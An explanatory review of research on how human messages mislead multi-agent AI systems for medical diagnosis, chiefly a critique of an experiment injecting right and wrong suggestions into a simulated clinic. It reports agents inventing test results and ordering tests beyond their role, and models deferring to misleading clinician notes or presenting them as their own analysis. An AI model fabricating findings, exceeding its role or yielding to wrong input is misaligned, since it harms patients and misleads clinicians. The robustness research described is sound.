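# How human input can mislead multi-agent AI systems for medical diagnosis

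## What is a multi-agent clinical system, and where can a person intervene?

A multi-agent clinical system is a group of language models that exchange messages to diagnose a patient. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when developers give it a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a way to order a blood test, and let it act in turns. One agent may question the patient while another reports test results and a third acts as the consulting cardiologist. Patients also describe symptoms, clinicians offer opinions, and someone at the hospital or the vendor writes the agents' instructions. Any of these people can be wrong, and how their mistakes affect the diagnosis depends largely on how the system passes messages.

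### One case, from complaint to diagnosis

Many research systems resemble a small clinic. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient agent, a doctor agent, a measurement agent that reports test results, and a moderator that grades the final answer. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this arrangement and adds a specialist agent and another that injects suggestions in place of a human. Both papers include enough sample instructions and replies to reconstruct how a heart attack case would proceed.

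The patient agent receives the symptoms and medical history and is told to answer briefly, invent nothing and never name the disease. The doctor agent starts with only a short objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath. It asks a question and the patient agent answers. In Liu and colleagues' version, the doctor agent also ends each turn with its single best diagnosis, so the researchers can follow its reasoning from turn to turn. At some point the doctor agent requests an electrocardiogram and blood markers. The measurement agent looks these up in the case file and returns a characteristic change in three leads of the electrocardiogram and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

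After ten turns with the patient, the doctor agent can either consult a specialist agent of its choice, presumably a cardiologist here, for up to five turns or skip the consultation. The specialist reads the conversation so far and comments in a few sentences, but never handles the case itself. The doctor agent then commits to a diagnosis, and another model answers yes or no to whether it matches the correct one.

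Everything in this design goes through the doctor agent, whose only information about the patient comes from the other agents. The simulation also differs from a hospital in how it handles missing test results. If the doctor agent requests a test that is not in the case file, Liu and colleagues' measurement agent reports normal readings, even if the test is for the disease the patient has.

### Simulated patients and real ones

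A simulated patient lets researchers run the same case many times, change one sentence, and attribute the difference in outcome to that sentence. Researchers can't do this with real patients, which is why much of the evidence on misleading input comes from simulations, particularly AgentClinic and its MedQA cases.

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. Each question sets out the whole case. Schmidgall and colleagues turned a random sample of the diagnostic questions into 215 interactive cases. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, sort the contents of each question into a structured file, then checked every file by hand. The patient agent gets the history and symptoms, the measurement agent gets the examination and test findings, the moderator gets the correct diagnosis, and the doctor agent gets the objective.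 Other versions of the benchmark draw on hospital records and on published case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The conversion makes the task much harder because the doctor agent has to find the information before it can reason about it. In a sample of dialogues that the researchers reviewed, a GPT-4 doctor agent extracted 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. Accuracy also varied with the length of the conversation. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with the standard limit of 20 turns. With 10 turns this fell to 25%, partly because the doctor agent sometimes gave no diagnosis. With 30 turns it fell to 43%, and Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this second drop to the growing amount of text.

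Those percentages are history. The best model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62%, and far stronger models have since replaced it. The weaknesses of the test setting have aged less:

- The companies behind the commercial models do not disclose their training data, so a model may have met the MedQA questions, with their answers, before the test.
- The choice of model for the *patient* shifts the *doctor's* score. GPT-4 as doctor reached 52% with a GPT-4 patient and 46% with a patient played by Mixtral, an open model.
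- Three clinicians rated 20 dialogues for realism and gave the patient agent 6.7 out of 10 and the doctor agent 6.2. The three were co-authors of the paper.
- Three physicians took the same test and averaged 54%, with a margin of 28.5 points either way, which is too wide to serve as a human yardstick.

AgentClinic is still suitable for comparing a run with a wrong suggestion against the same run without one, since most of its flaws affect both runs. But a system's absolute accuracy on these cases is weak evidence of how it would do in a ward.

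Systems designed for real patients work differently. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DxDirector-7B, a model that starts from a patient's vague complaint and decides at each step what to find out next. It answers questions of medical knowledge itself and assigns physical work, such as an examination or a scan, to a physician, who types in the result. A separate model monitors for high-risk situations, and the physician can take over at any time and makes the final decision. DxDirector-7B is one model working in steps, so it is not strictly a multi-agent system, but it shows how people take part in a deployment, where the physician supplies much of the evidence. Most of the testing was still simulated, with a GPT-4o program playing the physician for the large public datasets. Specialists judged the model's output on 160 real hospital cases.

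### Why several agents, and who talks to whom

*A Survey of LLM-based Multi-agent Systems in Medicine* (2025), a preprint covering 50 papers, gives the usual reasons for using more than one agent. Single models produce false information, lack specialist depth and make errors in long chains of reasoning. Designers hope to reduce these problems by dividing work among agents the way hospitals divide it among staff. Some assign agents to specialties, others to stages of care or levels of seniority. In one surveyed system, a resident agent proposes a diagnosis, a second resident agent looks for signs of cognitive bias (a systematic error of judgment, such as clinging to a first impression), and a senior physician agent corrects them both.

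The hope is that the second reader will notice something the first missed. This is plausible when the readers have different knowledge or evidence, but less obvious when every agent runs on the same underlying model, as in Liu and colleagues' system, where the specialist differs from the doctor only in its instructions. The survey raises the related worry that an agent may reproduce a specialist's language without the reasoning, and so sound authoritative while being wrong.

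Designers also have to choose a topology, meaning the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, work with four:

- In a layered system the agents work in sequence, each passing its output along, and the last one writes the answer.
- In a shared pool every agent reads from and writes to a common record, and a majority vote settles the answer.
- In a centralized system the specialists report to a leader, who decides.
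- In a decentralized system the agents message one another directly, without a leader, and again the majority decides.

The clinic in the heart-attack example is closest to the centralized pattern, with the doctor agent as leader. The choice of topology seems to matter little on ordinary questions. In Chen and colleagues' test of 100 randomly chosen MedQA cases, the four topologies answered between 74.8% and 77.2% correctly, a difference chance could easily explain. *Multi-Turn LLM Systems for Diagnostic Decision-Making*, however, varied roles, protocols and architecture inside AgentClinic and found meaningful differences in accuracy. The two results are compatible, because agents have less information to lose between them when a question states all the facts than when the facts emerge in conversation.

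### When the best parts make a worse system

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information can be lost between agents. The study used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to one hospital's emergency department with acute abdominal pain. All of them had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The researchers divided the diagnostic work among three agents. The first ordered examinations, blood tests and scans, the second labeled each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and the third produced a ranked list of diagnoses.

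In the worked example, a 27-year-old man has pain that began around the navel 18 hours earlier and has moved to the lower right of the abdomen. The first tests show a high white-cell count and high C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. A scan then shows a swollen appendix, and acute appendicitis moves to the top of the list of possible diagnoses.

Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases to develop the prompts. On half of the rest, they had each of eight models do all three jobs alone and noted which model did each job best. They combined the winners into a "best of breed" system, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o ordered tests, its GPT-4.1 read the laboratory values and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. On the other 1,190 cases, they compared this system with 25 other multi-agent systems and with the eight single models.

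They scored the diagnoses by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the system's list. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first diagnosis. Top-3 and top-5 also count a correct diagnosis lower on the list, which a physician reading it might still notice. For the same set of answers, accuracy cannot fall as k grows.

| System (1,190 test cases) | Top-1 (%) | Top-3 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
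|---|---|---|---|
| Best multi-agent system | 77.39 | 86.05 | 88.57 |
| Best single agent | 75.63 | 83.87 | 87.65 |
| Best of breed | 67.65 | 76.05 | 79.16 |

The best-of-breed system, which had the best parts, beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents. It scored nearly ten points below the best multi-agent system. This gap is slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best system on the same test cases, but the poor result does not depend on that one comparison.

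The failure began with the agent that ordered tests. The researchers chose GPT-4o for this role because it covered many of the tests that guidelines recommend while ordering few in total. Working alone on the first half of the cases, it covered 64% of the recommended categories. As the first agent in the best-of-breed system, it covered only 46% and sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. Gemini then had to make a diagnosis with too little information. In 13.87% of cases it tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and it invented test results equally often. The best multi-agent system, in which Gemini ordered the tests and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, invented results in 0.42% of cases.

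"Paradox" is perhaps a strong word for this. GPT-4o was chosen using a score that had no measurable correlation with diagnostic accuracy across the systems, so part of the problem is that "best" meant efficient. The pairing of models also mattered, since accuracy was 71.85% with the same first two agents and Meta's Llama 3.3 in place of Gemini. The study covered only four diseases at one hospital and used a simple chain of agents, which limits how far the finding generalizes.

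The study also found no general advantage for teams. Multi-agent systems were better at ordering tests and reading laboratory values, but in pairwise comparisons of diagnostic accuracy they beat single agents only 52.9% of the time, which is not a significant difference. A person's message enters the same chain as the agents' messages. An agent that receives a poor message from its neighbour may compensate badly, and nothing in the design guarantees that a third agent will notice.

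### Where a person's words enter

A person can first intervene before any patient arrives, by writing the standing instructions that each agent receives at the start of every case. Schmidgall and colleagues used these instructions to plant 23 kinds of bias, for example by having the doctor agent lean towards a disease that it had supposedly just diagnosed in a similar patient. Cognitive biases of this sort lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 50.3% and Mixtral's from 37% to 29%. Both models are old, and GPT-4's small drop is hard to interpret because the experiment partly measures whether a model will follow such instructions. GPT-4 openly refused to do so in 25 of 215 dialogues with a gender-bias instruction.

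The medical record is the next place where a person can intervene. Bedi and colleagues blanked out every mention of the primary diagnosis in their cases so that the agents couldn't copy it. A deployed system would read the record with earlier clinicians' conclusions still in it, including the mistaken ones.

The patient's account can mislead in a similar way. Some of AgentClinic's patient agents are convinced they have a particular disease after reading about it on the internet. Cognitive biases in the patient agent lowered GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy from 52% to 48%, a larger drop than cognitive biases in the doctor agent caused.

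During the case, a clinician may offer a suggestion. The injected messages in Liu and colleagues' experiment imitate this kind of input. In a system like DxDirector-7B, the clinician also types in findings on request and can easily include an interpretation with them ("tender abdomen, probably just constipation"). Most current designs allow less human input. *A Survey of LLM-based Multi-agent Systems in Medicine* observes that they often reduce the clinician to a final validation step, and it recommends letting experts steer the discussion and settle disputes between agents. That would add knowledge the agents lack, but it would also create more points where mistakes could enter.

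The last entry point comes after the system has given its first answer. A clinician disagrees and explains why, and the system has to either keep its diagnosis or drop it. Whether readiness to change the answer is good or bad depends entirely on who is right, which the system has no independent way to determine.

At any of these points, the misleading text may come from an honest error, a biased instruction or a deliberate attack. A physician who suggests acid reflux for the man with the heart attack has made an honest error, and the symptoms partly support the suggestion. A biased instruction skews every case the agent handles, often without anyone intending harm. An attacker wants the wrong outcome and may fabricate studies or laboratory values to get it.

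The words can look identical in all three situations, but the remedies differ. Checking the sender's identity may keep an attacker out, but it won't stop a mistaken colleague with a valid login. Auditing the standing instructions can uncover a bias that would not be visible in any single conversation. The distinction also matters when reading the experiments, because researchers often simulate honest mistakes with deliberate ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, the program that stands in for the human already has the correct diagnosis when it writes the wrong suggestion.

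## What happens when a suggestion is injected in the middle of a simulated diagnosis?

In the most direct experiment on this question, Liu and colleagues ran a simulated clinic with and without an extra message to the doctor agent, then compared the final diagnoses. A wrong suggestion led to one fewer correct diagnosis among 50 simulated patients, but seven fewer in a different selection of 25. They presented the work at two 2025 workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and released the full paper as a preprint in September 2026. They report in the abstract that right suggestions raised accuracy by up to 40% and wrong ones lowered it by up to 6%. However, the 40% figure appears to rely on a baseline from another experiment, and the paper's tables include losses far larger than 6%. There is better evidence that the doctor agent responds to the content of a suggestion.

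### How a program plays the human

All five agents run on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Four of them appeared in the heart attack example. A full case has 15 turns, 10 with the patient and five with the specialist, and a message could arrive at any turn.

The fifth agent, which Liu and colleagues call the priming agent, stands in for the human. It uses the conversation so far and the correct diagnosis to write a message, which the doctor agent receives just before its turn. The message makes a right or wrong suggestion, with or without two or three sentences of reasoning. A typical wrong suggestion is asthma, with "exercise-induced asthma" as the subcategory. The published examples don't give the sender's name, title or credentials.

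The right suggestions nearly give away the answer. The priming agent's general instructions forbid it to state the correct diagnosis, but the specific prompt for a right suggestion tells it to. In the transcripts it does something in between, such as recommending dermatology and the subcategory "cutaneous cysts" for a patient whose neck swelling is an epidermoid cyst. A real colleague would have the same incomplete evidence as the system, so they couldn't help this reliably.

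The wrong suggestions are also artificial. A physician usually errs because the symptoms resemble those of another disease. The priming agent only has to avoid the right answer, so some of its suggestions are plausible and others are absurd. Averaging the effects of both kinds could understate the harm of an honest mistake.

Liu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to 0.05, close to the minimum. They report that repeated runs then followed the same diagnostic path. Two runs of a case should therefore be nearly identical until the message arrives, which makes it easier to compare them. The study took about 30 hours and cost about $150 in fees.

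### Choosing the turn to interrupt

Liu and colleagues wanted to interrupt the doctor agent when its reasoning was least stable, so they looked for sharp changes in its working diagnosis from one turn to the next.

To measure a change, they converted each diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then compared consecutive embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

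$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (4, 1) for heart attack, (3, 2) for unstable angina and (1, 4) for acid reflux. A doctor agent that changes its diagnosis from heart attack to unstable angina scores 14 / (√17 × √13), or 0.94. Changing from heart attack to acid reflux scores 8 / 17, or 0.47. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and Liu and colleagues do not name the model that produced theirs.

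They ran all 214 cases without any message and ranked the similarity scores. They defined a fault point as any turn with a score in the lowest tenth, which lay below 0.5462. The heart attack agent's jump to acid reflux would therefore count, but its move to angina would not. If a case had several fault points, they used the one with the lowest score. They then reran the case and inserted the message at that turn.

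The most common score was 1.0, meaning the diagnosis had not changed. Fault points were most frequent at turns 2 and 3, when the doctor agent had just begun to question the patient, and at turn 11, when the specialist entered.

The measure depends on how diagnoses are worded as well as what they mean medically. Viral meningitis usually clears up by itself, while bacterial meningitis can kill within a day, but the two phrases are similar enough that the threshold could easily miss a switch between them.

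### What the suggestions did

Without an injected suggestion, the doctor agent diagnosed 58% of the 214 cases correctly. The main comparison apparently used 50 of those cases, on which the system's accuracy without a suggestion was 50%. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 56%, or to 60% when it included reasons. Wrong suggestions lowered it to 48%, with or without reasons.

Liu and colleagues call this a near-symmetry and conclude that the system is as sensitive to misleading input as to helpful input. In numbers of patients, though, the right suggestions led to three and five more correct diagnoses, while the wrong ones each led to one fewer.

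The small size of the gain is more surprising. The doctor agent still got 20 of the 50 cases wrong, even though a program that had the correct diagnosis pointed it in that direction. Either the agent gave the suggestion little weight, or it followed the general direction and then chose the wrong disease. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

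The effects were larger in a second experiment, on 25 cases that had a fault point in both the patient and specialist phases. Liu and colleagues inserted the message in one phase or both.

| Suggestion (25 cases, top-1 accuracy) | Patient phase (%) | Specialist phase (%) | Both phases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | 60 | 60 | 76 |
| Right, with reasons | 64 | 52 | 60 |
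| Wrong | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32 | 48 | 36 |

A wrong suggestion during the patient phase cut the number of correct diagnoses from 15 to eight. Correct suggestions had almost no effect unless they came in both phases and without reasons. The paper's table shows that the patient phase was more fragile than the specialist phase, although the text describes the opposite. This may be because an early suggestion can still change which questions the doctor agent asks, whereas by turn 11 the patient has already answered them.

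Wrong suggestions in both phases moved the correct diagnosis down the list from first place in five or six cases, yet they raised top-5 accuracy from 72% to 84%. A physician who reads the whole list would therefore be misled less than one who reads only the first line. This pattern may be peculiar to these 25 cases, since no message raised top-3 accuracy above the baseline in the experiment on biased suggestions described below.

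Repeating a wrong suggestion seemed to lower accuracy somewhat. When wrong suggestions came without reasons, accuracy was 44% with one or two fault points and 36% with three, a difference of two patients. When they came with reasons, accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% however often they were repeated. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy with right suggestions held steady at 56% to 60%, but the table shows 48% for two fault points.

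The paper also reports that the doctor agent requested more tests and disagreed more often with the specialist after wrong suggestions. After right ones, it tended to settle on a diagnosis early and sometimes skipped the specialist. Both effects are plausible, but Liu and colleagues give no numbers for either in the main experiment. The only table that counts tests under all four kinds of suggestion comes from a separate experiment, and it shows an average of 0.8 or 0.9 tests per case in every condition.

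### Nine biased ways of being wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a wrong suggestion does more damage when it carries a cognitive bias. They gave the priming agent one of nine descriptions of a biased clinician and asked it to write a wrong suggestion with reasons that fit the description. The descriptions came from an earlier study with a nearly identical system, *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That study put them into the doctor agent's own instructions and measured losses of up to 32 points.

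| Bias | What the priming agent was told, in brief | Top-1 (%) | Top-3 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | You are certain without further tests | 44 | 72 | 76 |
| Availability | You saw three similar cancer patients this week | 46 | 70 | 72 |
| Status quo | Your hospital has called these symptoms cancer for ten years | 46 | 66 | 70 |
| Sunk cost | You have already put much time into the cancer diagnosis | 46 | 70 | 72 |
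| Premature closure | You decided on cancer early and stopped looking | 48 | 70 | 74 |
| Confirmation | You start out confident that it is cancer | 48 | 74 | 80 |
| Anchoring | The patient mentioned chest pain early and it dominates your thinking | 50 | 74 | 78 |
| Omission | You hesitate to recommend aggressive treatment | 50 | 72 | 76 |
| Representative heuristic | The symptoms match the textbook picture of cancer | 52 | 74 | 78 |
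| Baseline | No message | 50 | 76 | 78 |

The right comparison for this table is the 48% from an ordinary wrong suggestion with reasons, not the baseline, because each of these messages is also a wrong suggestion with reasons. The nine biased versions average 47.8%, so adding bias to the wrong suggestion had no measurable effect. Their range of 44% to 52% is a difference of two patients in either direction from 48%.

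The descriptions may also be much weaker by the time they reach the doctor agent. The overconfident priming agent, for instance, was meant to convey certainty but produced a mild paragraph that proposed an inflammatory muscle disease "in my experience". The doctor agent then considered 9.7 diagnoses on average, the most in the experiment, compared with 8.8 at baseline.

### Three conversations

The transcripts better illustrate how a wrong suggestion can do harm. In one, a patient taking the antipsychotic haloperidol is confused, feverish and stiff. The priming agent suggests viral encephalitis, a brain infection, and explains that the symptoms fit. The doctor agent calls this "an important consideration", then points to the rigidity, the sweating and the haloperidol and says that neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotics, remains a strong possibility.

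Liu and colleagues interpret the exchange as a sign that the suggestion destabilized the doctor agent before it recovered, but the agent concedes and objects in the same reply. A consultant could say "good thought, but look at the medication" without having wavered.

In the second conversation, a patient has a rectal mass and bleeds every day. The priming agent suggests diabetes three times, but the doctor agent never pursues it and keeps asking about swelling, appetite and signs of anemia. Liu and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on the suggestion's timing and plausibility, though plausibility alone would explain both transcripts.

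The third case goes wrong. A baby has a swollen abdomen and feeds poorly, and the correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells that move its contents. The priming agent suggests an abdominal tumor. The doctor agent then asks about lumps, bruising and pallor, and investigates two childhood cancers. It misses the constipation and the delay in the baby's first stool, which would have suggested a bowel problem.

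The suggestion caused harm by influencing the questions the doctor agent asked. The patient agent reveals symptoms only when asked, so a doctor agent pursuing a wrong diagnosis can gather evidence that looks consistent with it. This effect can't appear in an exam question that presents the whole case at once.

### Where the headline numbers come from

The loss of "up to 6%" matches the overconfidence row in the table of biases, where accuracy fell from 50% to 44%, or three fewer correct diagnoses among 50 patients. The 95% interval around 44% runs from about 31% to 58% by the Wilson method, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, so the 50% baseline is well within it.

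Comparing the same patients with and without the message would be a more sensitive test, because only patients whose outcome changed provide evidence of its effect. Liu and colleagues do not report how many diagnoses changed in each direction, but we can work out the case most favorable to finding an effect. If the overconfident message made three correct diagnoses wrong and corrected none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four. Even the largest gain among the 50 cases, five more correct diagnoses after right suggestions with reasons, could arise by chance one time in 16.

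The fall from 60% to 32% in the patient phase is better supported. If seven diagnoses went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in 64. If nine were lost and two gained, which fits the table equally well, the figure is one in 15. The abstract omits this 28-point drop, the largest apparent loss in the paper, and quotes one that is indistinguishable from no effect.

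The gain of "up to 40%" is harder to trace. Against the baselines of 50% and 60%, no suggestion produced a gain of more than 16 points. A gain near 40 points appears only in two tables, where the paper uses a third baseline of 19.0%. In those tables, correct suggestions with reasons reached 60.0% (a gain of 41 points) and 57.1% (38 points).

The first of these tables covers the experiment with one, two or three fault points and gives the number of cases as 25. Each patient would then count for four percentage points, so accuracy could be 16% or 20% but not the reported 19%, which fits 4 correct out of 21. Several other entries in the table are also impossible with 25 cases. In the columns for one and two fault points, all four kinds of suggestion have identical top-3 scores, which is very unlikely if they came from separate runs.

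The other table does cover 21 cases, and the baseline probably belongs there. In that experiment, Liu and colleagues tried a stricter definition of a fault point, as a turn where the doctor agent's working diagnosis is far from the *correct* one. Only 21 of the 214 cases qualified. These cases were selected because the doctor agent had strayed from the correct diagnosis in the run without a message, so its accuracy in that run was bound to be low.

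Choosing cases this way makes almost any change look like an improvement, because the original conversation failed in most of them and any message changes how it continues. Even wrong suggestions beat the 19.0% baseline, reaching 28.6% or 33.3% depending on how a fault point was defined and whether the suggestions came with reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a wrong but structured message can prompt the doctor agent to reconsider. That may be true, but the selection of cases would produce the same result even without that effect.

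Alongside one transcript, the paper gives another version of the claim, that right suggestions improved accuracy "from a baseline of 32% to 76%". The 76% is the result for right suggestions in both phases, but the 32% is the score after *wrong* suggestions in the patient phase. The baseline for those cases was 60%.

Comparing right suggestions with wrong ones in the same experiment avoids relying on the baselines. On the 21 difficult cases, the doctor agent made 12 correct diagnoses when given right suggestions with reasons and six when given wrong ones. The paper contains 20 such comparisons, and right suggestions did better in 19 and equally well in one. Many of these experiments probably share patients, so they are not 20 independent confirmations. But the consistency is hard to attribute to chance, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the doctor agent uses what it is told.

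Another table breaks the results down by the patient's age, sex, habits and occupation. Liu and colleagues infer that the system may treat groups unequally, partly because accuracy among smokers fell from 66.7% with correct suggestions to 22.2% with wrong ones. The percentages imply that there were nine smokers, and Liu and colleagues warn that some groups are very small. The table also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether any group did worse than it would have without a message. The counts by sex and by smoking also add up to 53 patients, not 50.

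### Suggestions at a fixed moment

An appendix to the paper describes a larger experiment without fault points. The priming agent always spoke between the conversation with the patient and the specialist's turn, and it recommended a medical specialty.

| Suggestion | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.4 |
| Right specialty | 28.8 |
| Right specialty, with reasons | 30.2 |
| Wrong specialty | 26.9 |
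| Wrong specialty, with reasons | 29.7 |

Wrong suggestions did no measurable harm here. Runs with them scored slightly above the baseline, and when the suggestions came with reasons, the runs scored nearly as well as those with right suggestions. Liu and colleagues describe the data as 1,061 diagnostic scenarios, but the dataset has only 214 cases. The percentages fit 213 runs without a message and 212 for each of the four kinds of suggestion, for a total of 1,061, so the scenarios are almost certainly repeated runs of the same cases.

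With about 212 patients in each condition, the comparison between a wrong specialty and no message has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so a wrong specialty could still lower accuracy by six points. It is also unclear why the baseline was 25.4% when the same clinic diagnosed 58% of the same cases correctly in the main experiment. A different scoring rule might explain the gap, but the paper does not mention one.

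The type of suggestion also matters. "Consider neurology" leaves the doctor agent free to name any neurological disease, and the specialist may correct the course soon afterward. A wrong diagnosis with a subcategory is more specific. The result therefore shows that some bad advice does little harm, but we can't tell whether that was because of its timing or its vagueness.

### Are fault points more vulnerable than other turns?

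In their introduction, Liu and colleagues define a fault point as a moment when a small cue has a disproportionate influence, but their procedure finds the turns at which the diagnosis changed a great deal without any cue. To test whether an outside suggestion has the most effect at these turns, the researchers would need a control in which they give the same suggestions to the same patients at other turns, preferably at a similar stage of the conversation, and see whether the effect shrinks.

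The paper contains no control that isolates the effect of the turn at which a suggestion is injected. The fixed-moment experiment comes closest, but it also differs from the main one in the content of the suggestions, the number of patients and the baseline. Another appendix table gives average accuracy for interventions at each of four stages, from the patient interview to the final diagnosis. Accuracy ranged only from 86.2% to 88.3%, apparently counting a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten. But the table pools right and wrong suggestions, so a stage that amplified the effects of both would show no net effect.

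A more ordinary explanation for the timing of fault points is that these sharp changes of diagnosis cluster where the doctor agent has just learned something and its accuracy is improving fastest. A good clinician would often change their mind at such moments. In the paper's turn-by-turn results, the doctor agent's first guess was right in 43.9% of cases. Accuracy rose to 49.5% at turn 2 and 52.3% at turn 3, then more slowly to 57.9% by turn 10. It jumped to 61.2% at turn 11, when the specialist arrived.

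In the abstract on the conference listing, Liu and colleagues go further and call fault points "natural audit checkpoints", where a human could verify the system's work. Drift from one turn to the next is more practical for this purpose because software can calculate it during a live case, whereas the stricter definition requires the correct diagnosis and so works only in a simulation.

But an alarm based on drift would have two problems. The threshold always marks a tenth of all turns, however well the system performs, or about 1.4 alarms per patient if every case runs to 15 turns. The alarm would also miss cases where the doctor agent settles on a wrong diagnosis in its first turn and never reconsiders, because the similarity score would stay at 1.0. Before anyone relies on such checkpoints, someone has to show that cases with fault points end in error more often than cases without them,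 and the paper does not report this.

Adding the missing control would not have cost much, since the entire study cost $150. The shortage of cases is harder to fix. If suggestions change the outcome for one patient in five, a study needs about 430 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point loss, and this dataset has half that many.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Their agents receive every message complete and undistorted, unlike in real hospital handovers. All the agents run on one general-purpose model without specialist medical training. The MedQA cases are more orderly than real conversations with patients, and written prompts only approximate a real cognitive bias. Liu and colleagues do not list the small samples or the lack of a comparison with other turns as limitations.

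### Evidence from larger tests and newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment with 2026 models. Two other studies examine some of the same questions with many more cases, but neither uses a team of agents.

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on its own with 1,273 MedQA questions. The model saw the whole case and a list of possible answers, gave its answer, and then received a follow-up message. It answered 92.5% correctly at first. Its accuracy averaged 92.0% after messages that only asked it to think again, so the interruption itself had almost no effect. After messages that attributed a wrong answer to someone else, such as a colleague, its accuracy averaged 89.5%.

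This three-point loss is close to the two-point loss in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, and it is based on 25 times as many cases. The same model's accuracy fell much further, to 49.0%, when the follow-up was a paragraph of medically accurate text that favored the second most likely answer. A bare suggestion of the kind Liu and colleagues injected may therefore be among the milder forms of misleading input. However, Manczak and colleagues' model already had all the facts, so it could not be led into asking the wrong questions, as the doctor agent was in the Hirschsprung case.

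*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test that includes 2026 models. The researchers built 1,050 cases from published reports and showed each one to a model one finding at a time. After each finding, the model either waited for more or committed to one of ten diagnoses. For each case, three other models had agreed on the turn at which the evidence first ruled out every alternative.

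In 318 of the cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that favored a particular wrong diagnosis. One example is a woman with infertility. Dye injected into her womb for an X-ray shows up in her large bowel, which reveals an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel. The added finding is an inflamed cervix with discharge, which supports chronic cervicitis but does not explain the dye in her bowel.

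The researchers wrote a strong and a weak version of each misleading finding. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 7 to 27 points more than the weak one in eight of nine models. Among the 2026 models, the difference was 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 17 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was only one point for the ninth model, the small Qwen3-8B, which usually answered too early for a later finding to change much. Newer and more capable models were not reliably harder to mislead.

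These numbers leave out any harm the weak version did, so they don't estimate the total harm. The added text was also a clinical finding rather than an opinion. Adding it is more like a physician typing a misread examination into the system than one asking, "Have you thought of encephalitis?"

The design allows a fairer comparison of timing, because each strong finding has a weak counterpart at the same point in the same case. Feng and colleagues measured how much more probability the models gave to the wrong diagnosis after the strong version than after the weak one. The median increase was 20 points when the finding came early, 24 points just before the evidence became sufficient and 26 points just after. In this test, the models remained easy to sway even when they had enough evidence for the right diagnosis. They had seen different amounts of evidence at the three points, so the small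 rise does not prove that late messages are worse. However, the similar increases count against the idea that only a few unstable turns need guarding.

Feng and colleagues also ran a check that Liu and colleagues' experiment lacks. At the same point in a case, they added either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant sentence, such as "The weather is sunny today." Neither added new information about the patient, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. If GPT-4.1 agents are anywhere near as sensitive to irrelevant text, a difference of one to three patients in 50 could come from adding any message, regardless of what it suggests.

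## How does a clinician's own reasoning change a model's diagnosis?

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from tests of single models rather than teams of agents. It matters for multi-agent systems because each agent is a single model, and a doctor agent reading a colleague's opinion is in much the same position as a chatbot reading a physician's notes. Single models are also easier to test in bulk, so researchers can run enough cases to separate an effect from chance, which Liu and colleagues mostly could not do. But these tests leave out the other agents, which might catch an error or repeat it.

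Lopez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models difficult hospital cases together with a clinician's notes. The models adopted much of what the clinician had written, good or bad, and presented it as their own analysis. Notes with the correct diagnosis made the models list it more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading notes made them list the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average and 29.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most affected model. When a clinician then disputed the model's choice, some models gave in to almost any argument and others to very few.

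### Sixty-one cases and two kinds of notes

The cases come from the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which describes a patient and then presents experts' explanations of how they reached the diagnosis. The researchers started with 78 records published between January 2024 and January 2026. A physician excluded 17, mostly because the opening description lacked the information needed to reach the diagnosis. For the remaining 61, the researchers kept the description and cut everything that revealed the experts' thinking.

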